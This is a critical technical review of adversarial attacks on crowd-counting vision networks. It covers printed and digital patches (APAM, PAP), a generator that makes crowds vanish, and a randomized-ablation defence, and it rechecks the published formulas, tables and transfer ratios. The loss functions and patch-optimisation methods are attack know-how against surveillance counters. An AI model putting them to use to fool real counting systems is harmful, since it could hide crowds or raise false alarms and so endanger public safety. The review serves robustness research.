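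Wu and colleagues attribute the two low counts to physical conditions such as the light and the size and position of the patch. They still regard the attack on MCNN and CMTL as a success because the error rates are high. But physical conditions can't be the whole explanation, because all five networks processed the same scene. The three networks that overcounted are also the three surrogates from the black-box attack. Wu and colleagues describe the printed patch only as "well-trained", but if it was the joint patch, that would help explain why it raised the counts of the networks used to build it and lowered those of the other two.

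An attacker who wanted to set off a false overcrowding alarm but didn't know which counter the mall used might have made the mall look empty instead.

Wu and colleagues admit that they designed the patch mainly for digital images and that their physical evaluation is "somewhat weak". They say they didn't address lighting, viewing angle or the influence of people. They also didn't test an ordinary poster of the same size for comparison or report the true number of people in the scene. Without the patch, the five estimates already ranged from 25 to 46. The jump from 35 to 379 is probably too large to be an accident, but one scene isn't enough to tell how often a printed patch would work.

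### Keeping 45 pixels

The defence adapts a method for image classifiers. Levine and Feizi (2019) used it in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* to protect a network that recognises handwritten digits against attackers who change a few pixels. The method makes many copies of the picture, keeps a different random set of k pixels in each copy and blanks out the rest. The network classifies every copy, and the method outputs the most common result. If the attacker changed only a few pixels, most copies contain none of them, so the attack can't affect how the network classifies those copies.

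For a picture with d pixels, of which the attacker changed n, the chance that a copy contains no changed pixel is

P = C(d − n, k) / C(d, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The share of votes for any digit can therefore move by at most 1 − P. The digit pictures have 784 pixels. If a copy keeps 45 of them and the attacker changed 8, P is about 0.62, so the share can move by at most 0.38. A digit with more than 88% of the votes then keeps its majority whatever the attacker does. With k = 45, Levine and Feizi's classifier recognised about 97% of the test digits, and for at least half of the pictures they could guarantee the correct answer against any change to 8 pixels.

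Wu and colleagues also chose k = 45, but for crowd photographs. They report a P of 0.98 for a 20×20 patch, 0.90 for 40×40, 0.66 for 81×81 and 0.18 for 163×163. When n is small compared with d, P is close to (1 − n/d)ᵏ, so these values fit a picture of about 717,000 pixels, of which an 81×81 patch covers 0.92%. Elsewhere they give its share as 1.25%, which would make P about 0.57.

### What the theorem guarantees

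If none of the 45 pixels lies in the patch, the ablated clean picture and the ablated attacked picture are identical, so the network gives the same map for both. For the 81×81 patch, this happens at least 66% of the time. In the remaining cases, nothing limits the network's output.

The study's theorem differs slightly from this. It gives 0.66 as an upper limit on the probability of any particular amount of overlap between the largest cells of the two maps. A network that outputs the same map for every input is a counterexample, because its overlap is always complete. Levine and Feizi's argument instead gives a lower limit on agreement, which is what a defence needs.

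Even with the inequality reversed, the theorem wouldn't bound the count. Multiplying every cell of a map by ten leaves the same cells ranked highest, so the overlap stays complete while the count grows tenfold, which is the change APAM aims for. In notes to the study's code, *Adv-Crowd-analysis*, the developer, harrywuhust2022, says it is still an open question how to measure robustness in regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class.

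The system can limit the patch's effect on the count by averaging the counts from many ablated copies, much as Zhang and Frank average predictions over noisy copies. If the count for each copy always lies between 0 and M, a patch that affects at most 34% of the copies can move the average by at most 0.34M. With M = 1,000, that is 340 people, a weak guarantee when the average crowd is 433. The bigger obstacle is that each ablated copy keeps only 45 pixels, too few for a network to count 433 heads.

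### What went into the tested networks

The tested networks almost certainly received complete pictures. Wu and colleagues say that they ablate pictures during training, and the published code does this in a retraining script. Neither the paper nor the code describes averaging or voting over ablated copies at test time. After retraining, MCNN's error on clean pictures was 117, hardly worse than the original 110. It could not have counted so well if each test picture had kept only one pixel in 16,000.

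It also isn't clear how many pixels the training pictures kept. The study gives this number, k, as 45 for its main results but as 5,000 in its illustration of the method. With 5,000 pixels, an 81×81 patch would contain about 46 of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be practically zero.

Wu and colleagues also retrained MCNN with larger values of k. The table compares MCNN's errors for the 81×81 patch with the chance that none of the retained pixels fall inside the patch, calculated for a picture of 717,000 pixels.

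| Pixels kept | Chance of missing the patch | Clean error | Error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.66 | 117 | 253 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 119 | 252 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 128 | 262 |

The defence's benefit probably comes from something other than missing the patch, perhaps from training on damaged pictures in general. If missing the patch were the cause, the error under attack should rise sharply as the chance of missing it falls from 0.66 to 0.16. It rises by only 9, while the clean error rises by 11. The theorem doesn't apply to networks that receive complete pictures, so the retrained counters have no certified protection against patches.

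What remains is an ordinary defence with a modest effect. The retraining lowered MCNN's error under the 81×81 patch from 318 to 253, still more than twice its clean error. The results for the other networks were similar or worse:

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | 81×81 patch, before | 81×81 patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 68 | 75 | 312 | 247 |
| CAN | 62 | 74 | 386 | 347 |
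| DA-Net | 72 | 90 | 147 | 141 |
| MCNN | 110 | 117 | 318 | 253 |
| CMTL | 101 | 115 | 313 | 276 |

The method barely helped DA-Net against the patch and made it 25% less accurate on clean pictures. But on MCNN, it beat adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pictures that contain patches. Adversarial training gave an error of 282 under attack and 121 on clean pictures.

Wu and colleagues describe the attacks on the retrained networks as white-box, but they don't say whether they optimised new patches against the new weights. If they reused the old patches, part of the improvement may exist only because those patches were optimised for different weights, and an attacker with the new weights could reverse some of it.

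## A patch designed to fool counters it was not built on

APAM was much weaker against networks whose weights the attacker didn't have. Liu and colleagues designed the Perceptual Adversarial Patch (PAP) to work better against such networks. They built patches on six density-map counters and tested every patch on all six. The counters were MCNN, CSRNet and CAN, which APAM's tests had also used, and BL, DM-Count and SASNet.

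PAP also produces one patch for all pictures. During the search, it places the patch at random positions and angles in many training pictures, so the attacker doesn't need the target photograph in advance.

### The two terms of the attack

APAM pulls the density map towards a fixed false map. PAP has no such target and pushes the density up as far as it will go. The attacker looks for the patch that maximises

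L_s + λL_p

with λ = 0.01. The first term is a weighted sum of the density map f(x′):

L_s = Σ Wᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(x′), where W = σ(I − f(x′))

Here I is the true density map, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights W make a cell matter more if the network underestimates the density there. Without them, the term would be the count. Liu and colleagues argue that each network handles some head sizes better than others, so a patch fitted to the surrogate's best sizes may fail on a network with different strengths. The weights are meant to make the patch also work on the sizes the surrogate misses.

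The weights hardly distinguish missed heads from empty ground, though. A cell with a true value of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.60 if the network predicts zero, while an empty cell predicted correctly gets 0.50. The weights change much more where the patch has already worked. If the network predicts three people in an empty cell, the weight there drops to 0.05. The term may therefore help mainly by spreading the false density over more cells.

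The second term uses Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of a picture drive a network's output. Inside the network are many feature maps Aᵏ, each a grid of responses to one kind of pattern. The method averages the gradient of the count over each feature map to get a weight wₖ, then calculates

S = ReLU(Σ wₖAᵏ) and L_p = Σ Sᵢⱼ

The attention map, S, is high where features that raise the count are strong. The six networks' attention maps look alike, with high values on people's heads, so Liu and colleagues expect a patch that draws one network's attention to draw the others' too, and away from the real crowd. But the formula adds up attention over the whole picture and doesn't reduce it on real heads. It also overlaps with the first term, because strengthening the features that raise the count tends to raise the density map.

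### How much each term adds

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the objective and measured transfer again. The table gives the MAE on ShanghaiTech A for patches built on CSRNet.

| Objective | MCNN | CAN | BL | DM-Count | SASNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 108 | 60 | 62 | 58 | 53 |
| Plain sum of the density map | 138 | 185 | 374 | 239 | 55 |
| Weighted sum | 143 | 190 | 386 | 240 | 55 |
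| Attention only | 116 | 95 | 252 | 153 | 54 |
| Weighted sum and attention | 147 | 213 | 388 | 249 | 56 |

Most of the effect comes from the plain sum, which raises the error on BL by 312, compared with 326 for the full method. The drop from removing the weights is never more than 12 here, though Liu and colleagues call it significant. The best evidence for the weights comes from patches built on CAN, where adding them raised BL's error from 309 to 409 and DM-Count's from 174 to 210. No figure comes with a spread over repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

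Dropping APAM's false map seems to matter more than either new idea. With DM-Count as the surrogate, APAM raised BL's error to 81, while the plain sum raised it to 727 and the full method to 748. The study's largest claimed black-box margin over APAM, 685.7, is for this pair, but that figure is the increase over BL's clean error, and the margin over APAM is 666.

### Six surrogates and six targets

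The next table gives the MAE on ShanghaiTech A for 81×81 patches. The attack is white-box where the row and column are the same network.

| Patch built on | MCNN | CSRNet | CAN | BL | DM-Count | SASNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 108 | 67 | 60 | 62 | 58 | 53 |
| MCNN | 909 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 62 | 54 |
| CSRNet | 147 | 568 | 213 | 388 | 249 | 56 |
| CAN | 148 | 321 | 513 | 413 | 219 | 56 |
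| BL | 119 | 80 | 73 | 1,091 | 520 | 55 |
| DM-Count | 116 | 88 | 83 | 748 | 751 | 57 |
| SASNet | 113 | 70 | 63 | 70 | 75 | 200 |

The study has no control perturbation, but the patches in the MCNN row can serve as a rough one. They are the same size and have a strongly optimised pattern, yet they raise the errors of the other five networks by less than 4. Covering people with a busily patterned square therefore explains very little of the 388 or the 748.

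Black-box errors are highest when patches are transferred between BL and DM-Count, which are almost the same network. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Loss for Crowd Count Estimation with Point Supervision*, built BL from VGG-19, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, and added three small layers that produce the density map. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Matching for Crowd Counting*, write that DM-Count uses "the same network as in the Bayesian loss paper".

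They differ mainly in the training loss. For each annotated head, BL's loss works out how likely each pixel is to belong to that head, multiplies the predicted density by that probability, and penalises the network if the total isn't 1:

Σₙ |1 − Σₘ p(head n | pixel m) · D(m)|

DM-Count's loss penalises a wrong total count directly. It then rescales the predicted map and the map of annotated dots so that each adds up to 1, and penalises differences between them, including how far density would have to move to turn one into the other.

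An attacker who builds a patch on DM-Count and uses it against BL has the right architecture, the same kind of pretrained backbone and the same training photographs. PAP's result of 748 shows that a different training loss gives little protection, but it is weak evidence that PAP can fool an unfamiliar design. The choice of attack method also matters less for this pair. An ordinary gradient-sign attack with momentum reached 704 from DM-Count to BL and 492 in the other direction, compared with PAP's 748 and 520.

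CSRNet and CAN are also related, since both start with the first ten layers of a pretrained VGG-16, according to *Context-Aware Crowd Counting* (2018). On ShanghaiTech A, each is the only surrogate whose patch greatly raises the other's error. CAN's patch brings CSRNet's error to 321, while the next best surrogate's patch brings it to 88. CSRNet's patch brings CAN's error to 213, compared with 83 for the next best.

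Transfer within these two pairs of networks is lopsided. CSRNet's patch raises BL's error to 388, but BL's patch raises CSRNet's only to 80, from a clean error of 67. The stronger direction can depend on the dataset. On ShanghaiTech A, CSRNet's patch raises DM-Count's error to 249, while DM-Count's patch raises CSRNet's only to 88. On ShanghaiTech B, the errors are 27 for DM-Count and 163 for CSRNet.

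### Choosing a surrogate without knowing the target

Liu and colleagues also compare PAP with six other transfer methods. For PAP and the other methods that use a single surrogate, they take the surrogate that worked best against each target. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't make that choice, so PAP's average over the five possible surrogates is a fairer figure for that case. One rival method builds a single patch on all five surrogates at once by maximising their average count, and it beats PAP's average on every target.

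| Target | PAP, best surrogate | PAP, average surrogate | One patch built on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN | 148 | 128 | 136 |
| CSRNet | 321 | 125 | 220 |
| CAN | 213 | 99 | 129 |
| BL | 748 | 336 | 651 |
| DM-Count | 520 | 225 | 403 |
| SASNet | 57 | 56 | 58 |

All six networks produce density maps, so, as Anisha and colleagues point out, transfer to point-regression models is untested. They reran PAP as a baseline for their attack on counters that also locate people, and list it among the methods whose MAE stays at 120 or less.

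### Multi-column and single-column networks

Liu and colleagues classify MCNN and SASNet as multi-column networks, which process the image in several parallel branches, and the other four as single-column. They conclude that attacks hardly transfer between the two groups, perhaps because multi-column networks are more complex and redundant. The results for ShanghaiTech A mostly fit this conclusion, but those for ShanghaiTech B do not.

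| Surrogate → target | A, no patch | A, patch | B, no patch | B, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASNet → CSRNet | 67 | 70 | 9 | 177 |
| SASNet → CAN | 60 | 63 | 8 | 115 |
| SASNet → BL | 62 | 70 | 8 | 40 |
| CSRNet → MCNN | 108 | 147 | 28 | 163 |
| BL → MCNN | 108 | 119 | 28 | 69 |
| MCNN → CSRNet | 67 | 70 | 9 | 11 |
| CSRNet → SASNet | 53 | 56 | 6 | 7 |

On ShanghaiTech B, SASNet is the best of the five surrogates for attacking CSRNet, and its patch multiplies CSRNet's error by 19. SASNet's patch also harms CAN more than CAN's own patch, which raised CAN's error to only 37. The claim also fails on ShanghaiTech A when the patch is larger. A 163×163 patch built on SASNet raised BL's error to 728, MCNN's to 444 and CSRNet's to 388.

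The study's results for 40×40 patches look wrong, so they don't help settle the question. Every 40×40 patch raises SASNet's error to between 106 and 110, whichever network it came from, while the larger 81×81 patches from other networks leave it below 57. SASNet's own 40×40 patch has the smallest effect of the six. Something other than the patch's pattern probably changed in the 40×40 test.

The evidence better supports two narrower findings, that MCNN is a poor surrogate and that SASNet is hard to fool with patches built on other networks. The number of columns doesn't explain either finding very well, since MCNN's patches have almost no effect on SASNet, the other network in its group.

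MCNN's size is a more likely reason. Li and colleagues give it about 128,000 weights, far too few to contain the VGG layers that the other five networks use. They also trained a single-column network with 84,000 weights, which had an error of 93 on ShanghaiTech A compared with MCNN's 110. They tested MCNN's three columns separately on 50 pictures, found that the errors rose and fell together, and concluded that the columns learn "nearly identical features". Similar errors don't prove that the features are the same, but the result casts doubt on one of the examples used to motivate PAP's weights. Liu and colleagues use the same three columns to illustrate how different parts of a network pick up different head sizes.

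SASNet's developers don't call it multi-column. Song, Wang and colleagues, in *To Choose or to Fuse?*, describe it as a multi-level network. It produces five density maps from different depths of one VGG-16 backbone, although each map comes from a small module with parallel branches. For each block of the picture, SASNet also estimates which depth is most reliable, and the final map is an average weighted by these estimates:

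D = Σᵢ cᵢDᵢ, where c₁ + … + c₅ = 1

This may explain SASNet's resistance. A pattern that creates false people at one depth loses much of its effect if the other depths don't respond or if that depth gets a low weight. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. An attacker with access to SASNet's weights can still raise its error to 200 with an 81×81 patch and to 1,802 with a 163×163 patch.

### Different training photographs

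In most of these tests, the surrogate and target were trained on the same photographs. Liu and colleagues also built a patch on a CSRNet trained on ShanghaiTech B and tested it on networks trained on A, and vice versa. The attack weakened by amounts ranging from small to about half, though they describe the loss as slight. On ShanghaiTech A, using a surrogate trained on the other dataset cut the rise in CAN's error by 8%, from 153 to 141, and the rise in DM-Count's by 49%, from 191 to 98.

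The patch built on the B version of CSRNet raised the A version's error to 155 and BL's to 265. The A version's own patch raised its error to 568. Knowing a network's architecture is therefore not always enough to build an effective patch, and a different network can be easier to fool than the same one trained on other photographs.

### The 110 photographs

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed a patch built on CSRNet and took 110 photographs with a phone in places such as schools, cafés and underground stations. They varied the angle, the lighting, the shape of the patch and the number of people, from none to a dense crowd. The black-box target, DM-Count, had an MAE of 135. This is much better evidence than the test by Wu and colleagues, which used a single pair of photographs per network.

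Liu and colleagues don't report the true counts, DM-Count's error in the same places without the patch, or a test with an ordinary poster. If the error without the patch was as high as DM-Count's 58 on ShanghaiTech A, the patch must still have changed the count by at least 77 people on average, and if it was about 7, as on ShanghaiTech B, by at least about 128.

The effect also varied a lot. The RMSE was 179, which together with the MAE implies that the errors had a standard deviation of about 117. The patch was never more than five metres from the camera, whereas surveillance cameras are often farther from a poster. DM-Count was also a favourable target, because CSRNet's patches transfer well to it on ShanghaiTech A. SASNet, the most accurate of the six networks on clean pictures, would have been a harder test.

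### Lowering the count

PAP can also aim for a lower count by minimising the two terms instead of maximising them, but this version barely works. On ShanghaiTech A, the white-box attack raised BL's error from 62 to 65, CSRNet's from 67 to 73 and DM-Count's from 58 to 66. The patches built on MCNN to raise counts had already raised BL's error to 64 without using BL's weights, so part of these small increases may come from simply having a square patch in the image.

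The likely reason is that a small patch can create a lot of false density in the cells it affects but can remove only the people the network would have counted there. An 81×81 patch covers only about four people in an average picture, so to lower the count much further, it has to affect cells well beyond its edges.

The largest black-box effect in this test came from a patch built on CAN. It brought BL's MAE to 99, which is oddly well above the 65 from BL's own patch. Liu and colleagues treat this as the black-box attack being stronger. But MAE doesn't show whether a count is too high or too low, so a patch that lowers CAN's count could be raising BL's.

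### Training on the patches

Liu and colleagues first trained networks on PAP patches as a defence, making new patches throughout training. Under white-box attack, DM-Count's error fell from 751 to 258, but its error on clean images rose from 58 to 73. BL's error under attack barely fell, from 1,091 to 1,076, and MCNN's rose from 909 to 1,581.

They also attacked networks retrained with the randomized ablation of Wu and colleagues. The retrained MCNN had an error of about 250 with patches from every surrogate. The patch from BL, one of those surrogates, had brought the original MCNN's error to only 119, so this defence may make some black-box attacks more effective.

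More surprisingly, they claim that training on PAP patches makes counters more accurate on ordinary pictures from other datasets. For this they made all the patches in advance and trained on equal numbers of clean and patched pictures. The table gives DM-Count's MAE on clean pictures from datasets it hadn't trained on. Among the comparison methods, Cutout puts blank squares in the training pictures and AugMix blends distorted copies of them.

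| Trained on → tested on | Normal training | Cutout | AugMix | APAM patches | PAP patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 22.8 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 23.6 | 17.5 |
| A → UCF-CC-50 | 418 | 397 | 467 | 422 | 382 |
| A → Crowd Surveillance | 24.9 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| B → A | 142 | 153 | 145 | 143 | 130 |
| B → UCF-CC-50 | 1,094 | 1,135 | 1,060 | 1,145 | 718 |
| B → Crowd Surveillance | 11.2 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 10.8 |

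PAP has the lowest error in all six tests, which is good evidence that the benefit is real, but in several tests ordinary augmentation does nearly as well. From A to B, blank squares alone give most of the improvement. The study's headline figure, a reduction of 376, comes from UCF-CC-50, which Ma and colleagues describe as 50 grey pictures with an average of 1,280 people. A few pictures can shift the average error in a set this small, and the remaining error of 718 is more than half the average crowd.

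The benefit also depends on making the patches in advance. When Liu and colleagues made new ones throughout training, DM-Count's error when trained on A and tested on B was 23.5, slightly worse than with normal training. They suggest that patches made this way fail to capture the features that networks share.

A simpler possibility is that the patches work as examples of things that resemble a crowd but aren't one. Adding a patch doesn't change the correct density map, so the network learns not to count the pattern. Tests on 351 pictures with difficult backgrounds and no people fit this explanation. Training on PAP patches lowered MCNN's average false count from 280 to 167 and DM-Count's from 10.2 to 7.5.

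## A perturbation that makes a crowd disappear

PAP's small patch could hardly lower a count, but a perturbation spread over the whole image covers every head. Anisha and colleagues used one to make networks miss people, and they were the first to test whether attacks transfer between density-map networks and point-regression models.

### A generator instead of a search

Most of the earlier attacks search for a perturbation step by step. Here the attacker trains a second network, the generator G, which turns a photograph x into a perturbation made for that photograph:

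δ = G(x) and x′ = x + δ

The attacker clips each value of δ to the range ±8/255. G is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in several steps to capture the context around each point, then enlarges the result to full size. Direct links carry fine detail from the shrinking steps to the enlarging steps.

During training, the surrogate's weights stay fixed. The attacker feeds x′ to the surrogate, calculates a loss from its output and adjusts G's weights to reduce that loss. After training, the attacker can perturb each new picture with a single pass through G and no longer needs the surrogate.

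One part of the loss depends on whether the surrogate outputs a density map or points. The other part keeps the perturbation faint and is the same for every surrogate.

### Lowering the peaks of a density map

For a density-map surrogate, the loss first finds the peaks. A peak is a cell that is at least as high as its eight neighbours and also reaches a set fraction of the map's highest value. The attacker then minimises

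(average density at the peaks) + η × (average density at near-peaks)

where near-peaks are cells between 80% and 100% of the threshold, and η sets their weight. This flattens the bumps that mark heads, so the count falls. The threshold depends on the map's own maximum and sinks along with it, which means there are always some peaks left to push down.

A second version is for pictures in which more than 70% of the peaks stand alone. It replaces the near-peak term with the peak's "prominence", the difference between the peak and the highest value in its 3×3 neighbourhood. But a peak is by definition that highest value, so the difference is always zero in the published formula. The two versions performed almost identically.

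### Lowering the confidence of each head

A point-regression model calculates a raw score l for each candidate, called a logit, which the sigmoid turns into a confidence s. The loss considers only candidates whose confidence exceeds a threshold τ, which drops from 0.5 to 0.3 during training. In pictures of more than 100 people, the attacker minimises the average of

l − log(1 − s)

A candidate with a logit of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 and contributes 4.13. At a logit of 0, its confidence is 0.5 and it contributes 0.69. The published formula has an extra minus sign in front, which would make training raise the confidences. This is presumably a misprint, since Anisha and colleagues say they aim to lower them.

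In sparser pictures, the loss is the average of |s − τ| × l. The weight |s − τ| is smallest for heads close to the threshold, although Anisha and colleagues write that it emphasises them. With τ = 0.5, a head with s = 0.51 gets a weight of 0.01, and a head with s = 0.95 gets 0.45.

Unlike the density loss, this loss can run out of targets, because it stops lowering a candidate's score once that score drops below τ. A head whose score the generator has lowered to 0.29 on the surrogate could still score above 0.5 on another network.

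### Four penalties on the perturbation

The shared part of the loss adds four penalties:

- size, the average squared value of δ
- roughness, the average difference between neighbouring pixels of δ
- frequency, the average strength of the waves into which a Fourier transform splits δ, from broad gradients to fine grain
- attention, the amount of perturbation outside the regions that Grad-CAM marks as important to the surrogate

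Anisha and colleagues expect fine grain to transfer badly because networks filter and shrink images differently. They expect the attention penalty to help transfer because networks with the same backbone should respond to the same regions.

The frequency penalty as published penalizes broad and fine waves equally and exempts only the average value of δ. A uniform tint is therefore the only change that neither this penalty nor the roughness penalty discourages. The size penalty has almost no effect. Its weight is 0.01, so even a perturbation at the full limit in every pixel would incur a penalty of only 0.01 × (8/255)², or about 0.00001.

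The ablation study on ShanghaiTech A tested the attack with different combinations of penalties. The table reports what Anisha and colleagues call the miss rate, the average of (C − C′)/C, where C is the reference count and C′ is the count under attack. Because this measures the shortfall in the total count, a false detection can cancel out a missed person.

| Penalties added to the attack loss | SASNet, near-peak version | SASNet, prominence version | P2PNet |
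|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 45.4% | 44.9% | 45.2% |
| Size, attention | 59.5% | 60.4% | 45.6% |
| Size, frequency | 60.5% | 60.5% | 43.7% |
| Size, roughness, frequency | 60.3% | 58.1% | 41.4% |
| All four | 60.9% | 60.9% | 45.1% |

For SASNet, either the attention penalty or the frequency penalty gives nearly the whole gain, and adding the other makes almost no difference. For P2PNet, all four penalties together do no better than the size penalty alone, which contradicts the study's conclusion that every component contributes. The ablation doesn't report how each penalty affects transfer, although transfer was the main reason for including two of them.

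### The transfer matrix

Anisha and colleagues trained a generator on each of seven networks and tested every generator on all seven. They classify P2PNet, PET and APGCC as point-regression models, and SASNet, FIDTM, HMoDE and Gramformer as density-map networks. FIDTM is borderline, since Hasan and Peng group it with the networks that output locations. The table gives the MAE on ShanghaiTech A.

| Built on | SASNet | P2PNet | FIDTM | PET | HMoDE | APGCC | Gramformer |
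|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 37 | 46 | 28 | 70 | 75 | 57 | 30 |
| SASNet | 301 | 420 | 339 | 365 | 250 | 398 | 258 |
| P2PNet | 281 | 317 | 269 | 256 | 190 | 225 | 221 |
| FIDTM | 313 | 427 | 353 | 374 | 251 | 408 | 277 |
| PET | 315 | 431 | 351 | 305 | 252 | 406 | 270 |
| HMoDE | 301 | 421 | 339 | 366 | 249 | 397 | 258 |
| APGCC | 268 | 298 | 257 | 232 | 172 | 313 | 203 |
| Gramformer | 298 | 419 | 339 | 364 | 249 | 398 | 255 |

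Every perturbation substantially increases every network's error. The white-box attacks multiply the error by seven on average, which is the study's headline figure. The same calculation for UCF-QNRF gives a factor of about two, because the errors there are high before any attack. Two other headline figures, increases of 9 and 9.67 times, come from attacks on one network, FIDTM, although Anisha and colleagues present the second as a result for point-regression methods.

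The published transfer ratios range from 0.55 (APGCC to HMoDE) to 1.69 (HMoDE to P2PNet) on ShanghaiTech A, and from 0.66 to 1.60 on UCF-QNRF. Anisha and colleagues conclude that an attacker without the target's weights can sometimes do more damage than one who has them, an effect they call "Super Transferability!" in their conference slides.

### Where the ratio of 1.69 comes from

The ratio for HMoDE and P2PNet is 421/249, which is high mainly because HMoDE's own error, 249, is low. Every other network has a larger error under the perturbation built on it, and no perturbation brings HMoDE's error above 252. With SASNet as the surrogate, P2PNet's error is 420, only one person per picture lower than with HMoDE, but the ratio is only 1.40 because SASNet's own error is 301.

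One row of the published ratios is also wrong. For perturbations built on FIDTM, Anisha and colleagues divided by 259.76 instead of FIDTM's error under its own perturbation, 353.08. The number 259.76 appears elsewhere in the study, as FIDTM's error under the attack built on SASNet. The corrected ratios are about a quarter lower:

| Target of the FIDTM perturbation | Published ratio | Corrected ratio |
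|---|---|---|
| SASNet | 1.21 | 0.89 |
| P2PNet | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| PET | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| HMoDE | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| APGCC | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Gramformer | 1.07 | 0.79 |

The correction leaves the extremes at 0.55 and 1.69. It also leaves 22 of the 42 ratios between different networks above 1, which is unusual. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) describes the normal pattern, in which repeated optimisation can overfit the surrogate, strengthening the white-box attack but weakening transfer. In this matrix, FIDTM is the only network most affected by its own perturbation.

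For the three point-regression models, the gap is large. P2PNet's own perturbation raises P2PNet's error to 317, while PET's raises it to 431. An attacker with P2PNet's weights could also use PET's perturbation, so a white-box attacker could cause an error of at least 431. The attack on confidences is therefore weaker than it could be, perhaps because its loss stops pushing heads below the threshold. Dividing by this low error of 317 then inflates the ratio.

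### The surrogate hardly matters

The rows for SASNet, HMoDE and Gramformer are almost the same. The errors from these three surrogates differ by at most four people on every target, and by at most two on UCF-QNRF, even though the surrogates have different designs and Anisha and colleagues trained a separate generator on each.

This might be partly because undercounting can't raise the MAE above the average crowd size, which is 433 in the official ShanghaiTech A test pictures. P2PNet's error is between 419 and 431 under five of the six perturbations built on other networks. If the study used those pictures, P2PNet misses at least 97% of the crowd under each of the five, and no surrogate could do much better.

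But HMoDE's error is far from any ceiling, and it is also between 249 and 252 under the same five perturbations. The target model seems to determine the error almost entirely, except that perturbations built on P2PNet or APGCC are weaker against every target.

Changing the training photographs makes little difference either. With generators trained on UCF-QNRF, SASNet's perturbation raises P2PNet's error on ShanghaiTech A to 421 instead of 420, and FIDTM's error to 338 instead of 339. The two main exceptions involve PET and APGCC. PET's error under most perturbations from other networks falls from about 365 to 293, for no obvious reason. Perturbations built on APGCC get stronger, raising P2PNet's error to 422, the level the other surrogates had already reached, instead of 298.

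Anisha and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared backbones, noting that P2PNet and SASNet both use VGG-16. Their results don't support this explanation very well. FIDTM has a different backbone, HRNet, but its perturbation harms P2PNet slightly more than SASNet's does. P2PNet and APGCC both output points, but P2PNet's perturbation is the least effective of the seven against APGCC.

This result could mean that the generators have all learned one pattern that fools counters in general, which would be a more serious weakness than ordinary transfer. It could also mean that they only degrade the image, and each network misses as many people as it would under any damage of that size and kind.

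### Which pictures the study tested

The clean errors don't match those from other studies. The table compares them for the five networks that Hasan and Peng also tested.

| Network | ShanghaiTech A, Anisha | ShanghaiTech A, Hasan and Peng | UCF-QNRF, Anisha | UCF-QNRF, Hasan and Peng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2PNet | 46 | 58 | 325 | 101 |
| PET | 70 | 52 | 393 | 101 |
| APGCC | 57 | 58 | 288 | 110 |
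| FIDTM | 28 | 67 | 279 | 107 |
| Gramformer | 30 | 60 | 290 | 81 |

Anisha and colleagues resized all pictures to 512×512 pixels to save memory, which probably explains much of the error on UCF-QNRF. The largest test picture there has 36 million pixels, so resizing makes it about 12 times smaller in each direction, and heads that were 35 pixels apart end up three pixels apart. The count therefore misses many people before the attack begins, which is why the attack only doubles the error.

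Resizing can't easily explain why FIDTM and Gramformer do so well on ShanghaiTech A, with errors about half the 57 and 55 their developers reported. The choice of test pictures may be responsible. Anisha and colleagues split FIDTM's results into pictures with fewer than 100 people, 100 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. Group sizes of 6, 83 and 11 pictures reproduce the overall error to within 0.01 in all twelve rows of that comparison. Those groups total 100 pictures, but the official test set has 182.

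These 100 pictures also seem more crowded than the official set. Dividing each group's error by its average shortfall suggests a mean of roughly 520 people, so P2PNet would have missed about four fifths of the crowd rather than 97%. On UCF-QNRF, several errors exceed 800, although the official test pictures average 719 people. About 30% of the tested pictures have more than 1,000 people, compared with fewer than a quarter of the official set. If some of the pictures came from the training data, that would also explain the low clean errors on ShanghaiTech A, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

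### Nineteen decibels

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close a changed picture is to the original:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the average squared change in a colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If no value can change by more than 8, the MSE can't exceed 64, so the PSNR is at least 30.1 decibels (dB).

Anisha and colleagues report a PSNR of about 19.2 dB, which corresponds to an MSE of about 775 and a typical change of 28 grey levels per pixel. That is three and a half times the stated limit, so either the perturbation exceeded the limit or something else also altered the images.

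The rival attacks have the same problem. Six of them optimise the perturbation for each picture under the same limit, and their PSNRs are between 20.6 and 20.8 dB. Four of these six differ by no more than 0.02 dB overall, with PSNRs of about 23.65 dB in sparse pictures and 17.43 dB in dense ones. Four different attacks are unlikely to produce such similar values, and noise with a fixed limit shouldn't get stronger as the crowd grows. Resizing would explain these values better, because dense pictures have more fine detail to lose.

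This doesn't explain the new attack's score, which stays between 18.8 and 19.3 dB in all three groups. In dense pictures it is higher than the rival attacks' 17.4 dB, so the new attack's pictures can't contain all the damage found in theirs. The perturbation itself may well be larger than 8 grey levels.

### The comparison with other attacks

The next table shows how FIDTM performed on ShanghaiTech A under each attack. SSIM, another measure of similarity, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical pictures. GE-AdvGAN also trains a generator, while DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that produces AI images, to alter the picture.

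| Attack | MAE | Average shortfall | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 4% | – | – |
| Six that optimise each picture | 69–78 | 10–12% | 20.6–20.8 | 0.84 |
| PAP | 33 | 6% | 22.5 | 0.98 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 111 | 16% | 23.2 | 0.88 |
| DiffAttack | 415 | 67% | 11.5 | 0.48 |
| New attack, built on SASNet | 260 | 50% | 19.3 | 0.82 |
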